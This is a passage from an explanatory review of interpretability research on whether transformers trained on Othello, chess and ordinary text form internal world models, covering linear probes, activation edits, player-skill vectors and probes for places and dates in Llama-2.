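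The researchers then tested whether the neurons did what the rules described. For each square, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. They switched off the neurons that respond to one pattern and measured the effect in positions where only that pattern made the move legal, and in positions where only the other one did. The table covers the 48 squares outside the central 4-by-4 area, where the effects were clearest:

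| Effect on the legal move | Pattern whose neurons they switched off | Other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in its probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Probability falls below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% |
| Probability falls below 1% of its original value | 7.7% of cases | 0.8% |

The neurons are specific to their patterns, but they are far from the whole mechanism. In about two thirds of cases, the move kept at least a tenth of its original probability. The researchers infer that the model also predicts moves in ways they have not found.

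These rules are mostly conditions on the state of the board, so they aren't evidence against an internal board. A complete list of the patterns that make a move legal is equivalent to the rule for legal moves, so a model could apply the rule correctly with one neuron for each pattern. The phrase "bag of heuristics" better describes the earlier layers, where rules like the one for A4 estimate who owns each disc and are sometimes wrong.

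### Is it a world model?

Nanda concluded from the linear probes that the model had learned the process behind the data, not just surface statistics about moves. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher, was unimpressed by the original nonlinear probes but took the linear ones seriously, especially after she and collaborators tried to disprove the result and failed. She still doubts, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, that the model has a world model in the full sense.

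Mitchell expects a world model to affect behaviour, be relevant to the task, be abstract and be easy to use. She accepts that the model's representation of the Othello board meets the first two conditions. She compares an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, with Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions by adding circles to circles. She thinks that if the bag-of-heuristics account is right, the Othello model is more like Ptolemy's system, usually accurate but hard to adapt to something new, such as a 10-by-10 board.

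Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, define a world model less strictly, as an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the state of whatever produces the data. The Othello model easily meets this definition. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) takes a middle position, treating the ability to track the state of the world as a form of understanding, though one unlike human understanding.

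The dispute is therefore partly about words, but tests of the model's behaviour can settle some of it. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes two. The model should accept the same continuations after any two lists of moves that lead to the same board. When two lists lead to different boards, it should recognise continuations that are legal after only one of them.

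*From States to Dynamics* reports that an Othello model trained on championship games accepted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. A model trained on random games did not have these problems. So evidence that one Othello network has a world model doesn't show that another trained on different data has one, even if both usually predict legal moves.

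The model would fail on Mitchell's 10-by-10 board however abstract its representation of the ordinary board was, because it has no tokens for the extra squares. Training one model on several games is a fairer test of how much its representation depends on the details of a single game.

### Other networks and other rules

Yuan and Søgaard's seven language models had different designs but learned very similar board features, which shows that the board is not peculiar to one small transformer. In a test of whether those features could be matched to the board without labelled examples, accuracy reached 99%. This strengthens the case that representing the board is a natural way to solve the task, but it doesn't show whether the seven models compute the board in the same way.

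Chawla and colleagues changed the game instead of the network. They trained transformers of the original size on 20 million games of a single kind, or on 40 million games split equally between two kinds. Besides classic Othello, they used three variants. The table also gives the average cosine similarity between probe directions for the variant and for classic Othello, within a model trained on both:

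| Variant | Difference from classic Othello | Similarity of directions |
|---|---|---|
| NoMidFlip | Only the two end discs of a trapped line flip | About 0.95 in early and late layers |
| DelFlank | Trapped discs disappear, a move must be next to one of the player's own discs, and the starting position differs | About 0.67 |
| Iago | Same rules, but with the tokens for the squares scrambled | About 0.03 |

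All the models predicted legal moves almost perfectly. Chawla and colleagues then used the probe for one game to edit the board in the other, and this worked nearly as well as using that game's own probe. For DelFlank, the edits worked better than the similarity of 0.67 would suggest.

The Iago directions had a similarity of only 0.03 to the classic ones, which is what random directions would give, but the rotation that best aligned the two sets raised it to 0.98. Rotations in 512 dimensions are flexible enough to raise the similarity of random sets to 0.68, so this result alone is only moderately impressive. For stronger evidence, Chawla and colleagues fitted one rotation to activations from all layers, then gave the model new classic games and rotated its activations at a single layer. The model then predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly when they rotated any layer except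 the last.

Sharing a board between games causes difficulties when the same moves lead to different positions. In classic Othello and NoMidFlip, a list of moves can be legal in both games but flip different discs. The games' directions differed most on the squares that most often had different contents in the two games. By the last layer, how often a square's contents differed accounted for 95% of the variation in how much the directions differed.

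The model also needs to estimate which game it is playing. Chawla and colleagues traced this estimate to the neurons of layer 4, one attention head in layer 5 and the neurons of layer 5 (numbering the layers from 1). They tested this circuit on lists of moves that fit both games, measuring the probability the model gave to next moves that are legal in only one of them. Classic Othello moves normally received 48% of this probability. Pushing the circuit towards classic Othello raised their share to 68%, and pushing it towards the other game cut their share to 1%. The same kind of push on the next most important head in layer 5 had no effect.

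With classic Othello and DelFlank, the model instead settled on one game early. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19 would still be legal in classic Othello at move 10. On longer move lists that were legal in both games, the classic probe was about 99% accurate and the DelFlank probe only 67%.

These results answer part of Mitchell's objection. A representation that works under different rules and a different set of tokens is more abstract than a collection of facts about one game. But the model trained on millions of examples of both games, so the experiment doesn't show that it could adapt to rules that weren't in its training data.

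### Separating squares from colours

An ordinary probe for the board has 192 directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states. Nothing in the probe connects "C3 is mine" with "C4 is mine" or with "C3 is yours". Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg tested whether the directions share parts. Their tensor product probe learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each state (which they call its colour), and computes the score for square s and colour c as

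score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B f꜀.

The probe calculates the matrix B from the activation by a fixed linear map. The score for each square and colour is still a weighted sum of the activation's entries, so this is a linear probe whose directions are restricted.

The probe used 52 numbers for each square and two for each colour, and was 99% accurate with 58% as many parameters as the ordinary probe. One of the two colour dimensions separates empty from occupied squares, and the other separates "mine" from "yours". A general method for compressing the 192 directions reached only 85% accuracy with the same number of parameters, so the division into squares and colours captures structure beyond general redundancy among the directions.

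The square vectors also reflect the layout of the board, although the model received only lists of moves. Roughly 60% of the vectors nearest to a square's own vector belonged to that square's neighbours on the board. The number of rows and columns between two squares accounted for 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were.

Lee and colleagues checked whether the probe could have produced this pattern by itself. They replaced the model's activations with sums of random vectors, one for each square and its colour, while keeping the same boards. The figure fell to 24%. It was 3% for a probe trained on boards where the colour of each square was drawn independently at random. Some of the layout therefore comes from regularities in Othello positions, but most doesn't. Lee and colleagues do not claim that the model stores squares and colours separately or multiplies them together.

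### What happens after an illegal move

*From States to Dynamics* tested what the model does with moves that break the rules, starting with moves the model generated itself. The model played 1,000 games by sampling from its predicted probabilities, and in 885 of them every move was legal. The error rate for its top prediction is much lower because sampling sometimes picks an unlikely move, and each game has nearly 60 moves where this can happen.

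They then took real games, replaced one move with an illegal one and trained linear probes on the activation at that move, after layer 5. A probe for legal against illegal moves was 89% accurate. Given one legal and one illegal move at random, it ranked them correctly about 94% of the time. A second probe classified each move as legal or as one of three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, failing to trap a disc, or making a move that only the opponent could make. It was 78% accurate, where guessing would give 25%.

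The probe performed worst on moves to occupied squares. This is odd because the model can identify occupied squares after the first attention step, whereas the other violations depend on which player owns the discs.

The researchers also looked for a warning sign that requires no labelled examples of illegal moves. They measured the distance between the activations at successive moves,

dₜ = ‖hₜ − hₜ₋₁‖,

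and compared it with the usual distance at that stage of a legal game. Steps tended to be shorter after an illegal move than before it. A score based on this change ranked an illegal move above a legal one 68% of the time, where chance is 50%. Breaking each activation into components with a sparse autoencoder, and measuring the distance between successive sets of components instead, raised this to 75%. Even so, the score is too unreliable to serve as an alarm: the threshold they chose for the original version caught 66% of illegal moves but also flagged 32% of legal ones.

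None of these tests shows that the model uses the information. Every move in its training games was legal, so recording whether the last move was legal would not have helped it during training. The probes may be detecting a side effect of how the model computes the board after an impossible move. The researchers left it to later work to test this by changing the activations.

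## Chess: pieces, player skill and strategic concepts

Researchers can probe for more in chess than in Othello. Each square can hold one of 12 kinds of piece instead of one of two discs, and players have names for many features of a position, such as threats and king safety. Online databases hold millions of human games, so researchers can train a model on these instead of on random moves.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

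McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, probed a program that learned chess only by playing against itself, without any human games. AlphaZero's neural network takes in the current position and earlier ones, and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. The full program also searches through possible continuations, but they studied the network alone. They asked whether it computes the concepts that people use to judge a position. They had no need to ask whether it represents where the pieces are, because it receives the board as input.

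McGrath and colleagues defined each concept as a function that turns a position into a number. For the bishop pair, the number is 1 if the player to move has bishops on both light and dark squares, and 0 otherwise. Many of the concepts came from the formula that Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, uses to evaluate positions, and McGrath and colleagues wrote 116 more. They fitted each probe on 50,000 to 100,000 positions from human games, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which sets many weights to exactly zero.

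They repeated this at each of the network's 20 blocks and for versions saved throughout training, and drew the results as "what–when–where" plots. Each plot takes one concept (the "what"), such as whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move, and shows the probe's score for every combination of training step ("when") and depth in the network ("where"). The scores at depth 0, which come from the raw input, and at step 0, which come from random weights, serve as baselines.

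For many concepts, the scores stayed low at every depth until about 32,000 of the million training steps. After that, scores rose quickly from block to block until about the tenth, then levelled off. The score for the checkmate threat kept rising through the whole network, perhaps because detecting the threat requires looking one move ahead. The errors of a probe for Stockfish's overall score also suggest some looking ahead. In all 12 of the extreme cases where this probe favoured White too much, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish handles such exchanges in its search, so its formula leaves them out, but AlphaZero's network may already account for them.

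A probe's score for a human concept can also fall as the network improves. In AlphaZero, the score for Stockfish's measure of threats first rose and then fell as the network became stronger. Perhaps AlphaZero came to evaluate threats differently from Stockfish, in which case the probe was measuring agreement with Stockfish's formula rather than the ability to detect threats.

McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's own evaluation of a position from the human concepts, using

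v = tanh(w·c + b),

where c lists the values of the concepts. When c contained only the differences in piece counts, the weights settled close to the values that beginners learn for each piece. With six broader concepts from Stockfish, material (the total value of the pieces) mattered early in training. King safety, threats and mobility gained most of their weight from about 32,000 steps, when the probes for them also improved.

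Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, compared games between different versions of AlphaZero before seeing these results. He found that the version trained for 16,000 steps often misjudged the value of material, while the version trained for 32,000 steps judged it well. The later version won all 100 games between the two.

This agreement makes the probe results more convincing, but they are still correlations, because nobody edited the activations to see whether AlphaZero's moves changed. Probes can also find only concepts that someone has labeled. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* therefore searches the network for concepts that people do not already have, without using labels.

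### A model that receives only the moves

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two transformers to predict the next character in the records of 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The models have to infer the board from text such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", in which every character is a token. "Nf3" means that a knight moves to f3, but it doesn't specify the knight's starting square. Squares can also empty and fill again, so a model can't find the empty ones just by checking which squares appear in the record, as it can in Othello.

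The smaller model has 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and the larger has 16 layers and 50 million. Their moves were legal 99.6% and 99.8% of the time, respectively. Against the weakest setting of the engine Stockfish 16, the larger model scored 64%, counting a draw as half a win. That setting has an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength based on results) of about 1,300. Memorisation can't explain this score, because all 100 games that Karvonen checked differed from every training game by the tenth turn.

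For each square and layer, a linear probe chose among 13 classes: empty, or one of six kinds of piece in either colour. Karvonen fitted one group of probes for White's moves and another for Black's, so that "white" always meant "mine" in one group and "yours" in the other. The probes trained on 10,000 games and faced 10,000 new ones in the test. The table gives the accuracy at the best layer, along with results for a probe of player skill:

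| Model | Contents of a square | Player skill |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, trained | 99.6% | 90.5% |
| 8 layers, trained | 99.1% | 88.6% |
| 16 layers, untrained | 74.7% | 69.3% |
| 8 layers, untrained | 75.0% | 70.2% |

Linear probes decoded the board most accurately at layer 6 in the smaller model, but didn't reach similar accuracy until layer 12 in the larger one. This may be surprising, since a deeper model could compute the board just as early and use the extra layers to choose a move.

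It is unclear whether probes on chess models need to treat White's and Black's moves separately. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports that linear probes on chess models worked only with "mine" and "yours" labels. But in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) used colour labels without separating the two players' moves and reached accuracies similar to Karvonen's. Storing colour directly would be more useful in chess than in Othello, since chess pieces never change colour and white and black pawns move in opposite directions. Different models may do this to different degrees.

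### From squares to whole boards

Most of the 75% accuracy from random weights requires no knowledge of the particular game. Half the squares are empty at the start, and every capture adds one more. Many pieces also stay on their starting squares for a long time. A probe that detects how far the game has gone can therefore predict the typical board at that stage.

*Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar, 2026) provides a direct check on this explanation. They trained a 12-layer chess model and fitted probes to its embeddings, which contain only the latest token and its position in the sequence. These probes still classified 78% of squares correctly, compared with a peak of 95% for probes on the middle layers.

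The untrained network's F1 score was also much higher for empty squares (about 0.82) than for bishops (about 0.48). After training, the score was above 0.97 for every kind of piece. When *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning* excluded empty squares and pieces on their starting squares, its linear probe's F1 score fell only from 0.99 to 0.98. The easy squares therefore explain most of the untrained network's score but very little of the trained network's.

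This is not true of every model. For a model that Balogh and Jelasity trained on 16 million Lichess games, the probe was 97.0% accurate overall, but 91.8% accurate on squares that held a piece or where the probe predicted one. For a model trained on 500,000 random games, the figures were 84.2% and 60.1%.

Accuracy per square also says little about how often the entire board is right. With an accuracy of 99.6%, the expected number of errors on a board is

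64 × 0.004 ≈ 0.26.

Each faulty board has at least one wrong square, so at most 26% of boards can be faulty and at least 74% must be completely correct. If errors on different squares were independent, about 77% of boards (0.996⁶⁴) would be completely correct. The true share could well be higher, because a probe that puts a piece on the wrong square usually gets two squares wrong. If every faulty board had at least two errors, at least 87% of boards would be completely correct.

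A reader raised this issue in a comment on an earlier write-up of the work, which reported 99.2% accuracy per square, noting that only half of the positions could be entirely right. The same calculation gives 0.51 expected errors per board, so the reader's figure is close to the worst case. Even so, errors are far rarer than with the untrained network, averaging about one wrong square per four boards instead of about 16 per board.

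### Removing a piece

To test whether the model uses this board, Karvonen chose 5,000 positions and found a piece that the model was about to move in each, such as a white pawn on c2. The intervention used the same vector arithmetic as the Othello edits, subtracting the probe's direction for that piece on that square at several layers without changing the text of the game. If the edit works, the model should choose moves that are legal on a board without the pawn. These are the percentages of legal moves, from five sampled moves per position:

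| Model | Legal on the real board | Legal with the piece removed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, no edit | 99.9 | 40.5 |
| 16 layers, edited | 85.4 | 92.0 |
| 8 layers, no edit | 99.8 | 41.0 |
| 8 layers, edited | 81.8 | 90.4 |

Without the edit, about 59% of the moves were illegal on the altered board, mostly because the model moved the piece that had been removed. The edit reduced this to 8% for the larger model. More of its moves also became illegal on the real board, which suggests that the edit worked, because some of them went to the square where the removed piece still stood.

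The edit had side effects. In one example, the probes no longer detected the pawn on c2, but their readings for the other pawns also became less distinct. Choosing the best edit strength for each position raised the share of legal moves to about 98%, but this is an upper limit because the choice required checking which strengths produced legal moves.

Editing a single layer of the smaller model worked best when that layer was in the middle. The share of legal moves was 85.5% after editing the fifth layer, 7.7% after editing the first and 42.5% after editing the last. Editing the last layer gave almost the same result as no edit, as in the Othello model. Editing the first gave a much worse result than no edit, probably because a push that strong disrupts the model when it comes too early.

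Karvonen did not report a comparison with random directions, but Davis and colleagues made one on their own model. After they removed a piece, the model put 41% of its probability on legal moves without an edit and 88.8% with an edit along the probe's direction. That edit left the model's top choice unchanged only 0.05% of the time, compared with 98.75% for random vectors of the same length, so the direction of the edit clearly matters, not just its size.

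Davis and colleagues also showed that edits can be combined. After the moves e2–e4 and d7–d5, the model assigned a 75.8% probability to moving White's e4 pawn, which can capture on d5. They edited four squares so that Black's pawns blocked the e4 pawn and left it nothing to capture. The model then assigned a 76% probability to moving the d2 pawn. Edits made with probes built from sparse autoencoders did much worse, barely improving on no edit.

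### Player skill

Human games, unlike random ones, reflect the players' skill. Strong and weak players are likely to continue the same position differently, so a model can predict the next move better if it estimates their skill. Karvonen first trained a probe to predict White's Elo rating from activations between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for a probe on an untrained network, but most players had similar ratings, so the comparison was hard to interpret.

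The final version therefore only had to separate players rated below 1,550 from those above 2,050, and reached 90.5% accuracy. The 69.3% accuracy on the untrained network presumably comes from traces of the moves themselves. Skill was most readable at the last layer, while the board was most readable earlier. Karvonen suggests that the model computes the board and some candidate moves while separately estimating skill, and combines them near the end.

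For the intervention, Karvonen averaged the activations from 2,000 games between strong players and subtracted the average from 2,000 games between weak ones. Adding the resulting skill vector should make the model play better, and subtracting it should make it play worse. The table gives scores against the weakest Stockfish setting over 5,000 games, in percent:

| Model and starting position | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
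|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 8 layers, normal | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

A plausible explanation for the large gain after random moves is that the model learned to predict what people would play rather than to win, and a game that starts with 20 random moves looks like one between very weak players. The skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill. Adding the vector seems to counteract that estimate and recover ability the model already had. A vector taken from the probe's weights did almost as well, raising the larger model's score to 42.2%.

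The drop in score when the vector is subtracted is weaker evidence, because many kinds of damage could make a model play badly. However, Karvonen checked that at least 98% of the model's moves remained legal.

Some newer models receive the player's rating directly. Maia-3, which imitates human players, represents a rating k as

e(k) = γ e(weak) + (1 − γ) e(strong), with γ = (5000 − k)/5000,

so its designers built skill in as a straight line between two learned vectors. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, changed only this rating and switched off attention heads one at a time. As the rating rose from 700 to 2,500, the heads that mattered for knight forks (a knight attacking two pieces at once) moved deeper by an average of 0.88 layers out of 8. The layer where a computation happens can therefore depend on the skill level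 the model is imitating, and the best layer for a probe may shift with it.

### Human games and unfamiliar positions

The Othello results left it unclear whether networks trained on realistic data would also form a usable representation of the board. The most successful model was trained on games of random legal moves, and Karvonen notes that the same methods worked poorly on the one trained on human games. If only random games produced a usable representation, we could infer little about models trained on ordinary text. The chess models show that human games can be enough, and that a model may also learn about the players.

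Karvonen suspected that the human Othello collection was too small, since the chess collection was about 120 times larger. Karvonen's experiment changed both the game and the amount of data, so it can't show on its own that the amount of data made the difference. But Balogh and Jelasity kept the game and network the same, and the probe's accuracy on pieces rose from 60.1% to 88.1% as they increased the number of random games from 500,000 to 10 million.

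They then tested how well their models followed the rules when an opponent tried to cause mistakes. The strongest opponent chose the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. Starting from openings in the training data, it caused an error in about 38% of games against the model trained on Lichess games. After openings of 60 random legal moves, this rose to 86%. In ordinary test games, 99.85% of the same model's moves were legal, so its high accuracy on human games did not reveal this weakness.

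Balogh and Jelasity also concluded that the board read by the probe played no causal role in most of their models. They found that the change in the activation that would most affect the probe's error was almost at right angles to the change that would most affect the model's error in predicting moves. An opponent that tried to mislead the probe was also less successful at causing illegal moves after the random openings than one that moved at random (24.5% against 49.5%). When the misleading opponent did cause the Lichess model to make an illegal move, that move was usually illegal on the probe's board too.

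Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer, so their results need not contradict the successful edits by Karvonen and by Davis and colleagues. Karvonen's edit also had almost no effect in the last layer. As in the Othello models, that layer comes too late for the board representation to affect the choice of moves. Their results are therefore good evidence that the board representation is unused in the last layer, but not that it is unused in the middle layers.

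Their attempt to improve the models supports the same conclusion. They trained some models to predict the next move and also, from the last layer, the board, which made the probe almost perfect. But for the Lichess model, the strongest opponent's success rate after 60 random moves fell only from 86% to 80%.

### Tracing the computation and testing pins

Researchers know less about how chess models compute the board state than about how the Othello model does. In *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations* (2025), Mei examines a transformer trained on game records and proposes an algorithm for how it computes the board state.

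In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied Leela Chess Zero, a strong program that takes the board position as input. They broke each layer's computation into many components instead of probing for chosen concepts. They then looked for the chess pattern that activated each component and used a rule to check their interpretation. One component detected the opponent's knights without error. Another seemed to detect checks that lead to the loss of a rook or queen. When it was active, the rule was met 71.5% of the time, but it was active in only 11.6% of the cases that met the rule. Such a concept may be spread over several components, which a probe could combine into one reading.

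A related problem with interventions is that a direction can change the output without being specific to its concept. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* shows this for absolute pins, in which a piece can't move away without exposing its king to attack. The network is a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays without search. A linear probe on its activations detected pins much better than probes on the raw board or an untrained network, and pushing the activations along the pin direction changed the model's evaluation of positions.

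The study then tested a "placebo" direction for a broader concept, whether a king is in line with a piece such as a rook or bishop. This direction was nearly at right angles to the pin direction, yet a push of the same size along it had a larger effect. Neither a high probe score nor a comparison with random directions would have revealed this. The edits also rarely changed the model's recommended move, even when they changed its evaluation, so they gave little evidence that the pin direction guides its choice of moves.

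## Places and dates in language models

In chess and Othello models, linear probes can be trained to predict the board, which a program can work out from the moves. With ordinary text, they can instead be trained to predict locations and dates, which many of the things described in the text have. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to predict the locations of places around the world and the dates of historical events and figures from a language model's activations.

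### Six collections of names

Gurnee and Tegmark used Meta's Llama-2 models, which have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Their three collections of places cover the world, the mainland United States and New York City, and include towns, lakes, bridges and colleges. For the world collection, they kept only places whose Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views over three years, since the models were probably trained on little text about the rest. The other three collections contain historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, and *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020.

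They ran each name through the model, recorded the residual stream at the name's last token, and used ridge regression to predict latitude and longitude, or the date. They also tried to keep the answer out of the inputs. For example, they rewrote "Dallas County, Iowa" as "Iowa's Dallas County", so that the last token would not be the name of a state. The table gives R² on names left out of the fit, at a layer 60% of the way through each model:

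| Collection | Names | 7B, linear | 13B, linear | 70B, linear | 70B, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| United States | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
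| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The scores rose steadily through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Nonlinear probes with 256 hidden units scored at most 0.02 higher than linear probes at any model size, and some scored lower.

Adding a question such as "What is the latitude and longitude of" before a place's name barely changed the probe's scores, so the model seems to compute the location even without the question. Adding ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores noticeably. For headlines, probing a full stop added at the end worked better than probing the last word, perhaps because the model combines information about a sentence there.

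### A map or a list of countries

A high score for the world doesn't require a map. Suppose the model stores only which country a place is in, along a separate direction u for each country, all at right angles. A probe for latitude could then use the weights

w = Σ (latitude of country c) × u꜀,

which would put every place at the centre of its country. The model would contain a list of countries, and the probe would have learned the geography from its labels. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, calculated how well this can work. Predicting the average position of each place's true country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, which is better than any of the Llama-2 probes.

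Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left whole countries out of the training data. If each country had only its own separate direction, the other countries would provide no information about a missing one. Ridge regression would give the missing country's direction no weight, so the probe would predict the same average location for every place in the missing countries.

They measured the result with the proximity error, which is the share of all the probe's predictions that fall closer to a place's true location than the prediction for that place does. Random guessing gives 0.5. These are the results for the 70B model:

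| Collection | What they left out | Error when included | Error when left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | A country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| United States | A state | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City | A borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | A century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | A decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | A year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The error for missing countries more than doubled but stayed far below 0.5. The probe tended to put a missing country in roughly the right direction but not the right spot. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model represents relative positions and the probe memorises how to convert them into degrees. They acknowledge that features for regions larger than a country could produce the same result. For example, a feature for "West Africa", learned from Ghana and Senegal, would put Mali in about the right place even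 if the model had no map.

Barenholtz made the test harder by leaving out whole continents. The R² for Llama-2-7B fell to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, which is worse than guessing the average. The probe might fail on longitude even if the model stored positions on a globe, because longitude is not a weighted sum of a point's three coordinates on a sphere. Latitude nearly is, so the probe's failure on latitude counts against a single latitude direction that works all over the world, at least in the 7B model.

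There is better evidence that models encode finer geography within a country. Barenholtz found that the world probe ordered places within countries poorly, with correlations of 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. However, nearly all the variation in location is between countries, so errors within them had little effect on the fit. When Barenholtz removed from the activations everything that country membership could predict and fitted a new probe to the remainder, the correlations rose to 0.55 and 0.53. Barenholtz did not analyse the separate US collection, where Gurnee and Tegmark's probe reached an R² of 0.80 on the same model. That probe may partly sort places by state, but it did far better than chance on states it had not been fitted to.

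Leaving one century out of the training data barely affected the probe's date predictions, but the probe still had examples from the centuries on either side. When Barenholtz left out one of five long periods at a time, the R² for year of death fell from 0.78 to 0.19. The typical error for people who died between 1600 and 1814 was 97 years, whereas always guessing the middle of that period would be off by only about 54 years if the deaths were evenly spread. The probe therefore finds roughly the right era but can hardly put people in order within it.

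### Neurons for place and time

Gurnee and Tegmark next looked for neurons whose input or output weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe. They found several whose activity closely followed the location or date of whatever was named, across different types of place or work. One neuron in layer 19 of the 7B model had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. Training produced these neurons without coordinates or dates as labels, and Gurnee and Tegmark consider this very strong evidence that the model uses features for location and date.

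They tested this neuron by giving the model the title and creator of a famous work, followed by "was written in 19", and holding the neuron at different values. This changed the predicted decade for a song, a film and a book. They also compared the neuron with nine others from the same layer. The experiment intervenes on the model, but it covers only one neuron and three works, and it changes the neuron rather than the probe's direction.

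They also set single neurons to zero and looked for the Wikipedia passages where the model's predictions worsened most. For one space neuron, nearly all of the ten worst cases concerned climate, often the code for a tropical climate in a standard classification. For another, half of the worst cases were phrases such as "one of the oldest cities in", where the next word was "Europe". These neurons evidently affect predictions about places, but the first may respond to climate, which varies with latitude, rather than to latitude itself.

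### The objection from word associations

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, accepted the probe results in *muddles about models* but rejected the conclusion. Marcus argued that texts often mention nearby cities together, such as Dallas and Austin or Chicago and Milwaukee, so a model can pick up a rough geography without having a map. Researchers had already recovered the rough layout of cities from word statistics in 2009. Marcus also quotes the computer scientist Ernie Davis, who noticed that the published map put a fair number of North American cities in the Atlantic. Davis proposed asking the model for the distance between one of these cities and a correctly placed one, to see whether the answer reflects the mistake. Davis bet that it wouldn't, which would suggest that the model doesn't use the map.

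Gurnee and Tegmark answer part of this criticism. They note that the earlier studies covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations, and they cite the neurons as evidence that the model uses this information. But they "conjecture, but do not show" that the model has a broader world model that it uses for prediction. They did not test word vectors on their own datasets.

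Barenholtz did, with the same kind of probe. One version averaged the fixed vectors of the words in each name. Another used Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article a single vector based on the words around links to it and on the articles it is linked with. Pythia-2.8B is a smaller open language model. All rows cover the same names:

| Representation | R², latitude and longitude | Median error | R², year of death | Median error |
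|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of GloVe word vectors | 0.48, 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec article vectors | 0.79, 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77, 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89, 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

Fixed word associations can therefore produce much of the score, and Garg found that even the spelling of the names accounts for a good deal of it. The comparison favors the article vectors, because each one already belongs to the right place or person, whereas a language model has to identify which one a name refers to. R² also does not reflect a large difference in precision for places, where Pythia and the article vectors score nearly the same but Pythia's typical error is half as large.

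### How word statistics produce a layout

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why coordinates should be readable by a weighted sum at all. Methods such as word2vec learn word vectors from how often pairs of words appear near each other. Karkada and colleagues assume that, for places or dates, this depends only on how common each word is and how far apart the two things are:

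P(i, j) = P(i) × P(j) × C(distance between i and j).

They proved that, for evenly spaced items, the main directions of variation in the word vectors then follow waves across the map or timeline, with the slowest waves first. If C falls off slowly with distance, the slowest wave on a timeline is close to half a cycle, rising from a trough at one end to a crest at the other. This wave is almost a straight line and alone accounts for about 99% of the variation in evenly spaced dates. Faster waves reduce the remaining error, so a linear probe needs only a few of them.

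US states are not evenly spaced, so Karkada and colleagues calculated the waves numerically, using only the distances between state centres. The slowest waves resembled the main patterns in word vectors, in text-embedding models (which turn whole passages into vectors) and in a large language model.

If this account is right, word statistics and a map are compatible explanations, because the statistics themselves arrange places by distance. Marcus is right that this takes no special understanding of geography, but later layers could still use the resulting layout.

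The account also suggests that a straight line only approximates what the model stores. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) re-examined Llama-2-7B using 29,503 works and 17,381 US places from Gurnee and Tegmark's collections. Its probe searches for curved functions of the year, rather than the year itself, that a weighted sum of the activation can predict, and it found several. Davis had complained that the original probe treated longitude as a line from −180 to 180 degrees whose ends never meet. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) found signs that an embedding model may represent longitude as a loop, much as language models represent the days of the week.

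### Using the directions to answer questions

In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the name of a city followed by "is located in the country of". They used a probe's gradients to change the activation at the city's last token so that the probe's predicted coordinates moved closer to the city's true coordinates or further away. Moving them closer raised the model's next-word accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points, while moving them away cut it by about 50 points, to nearly zero.

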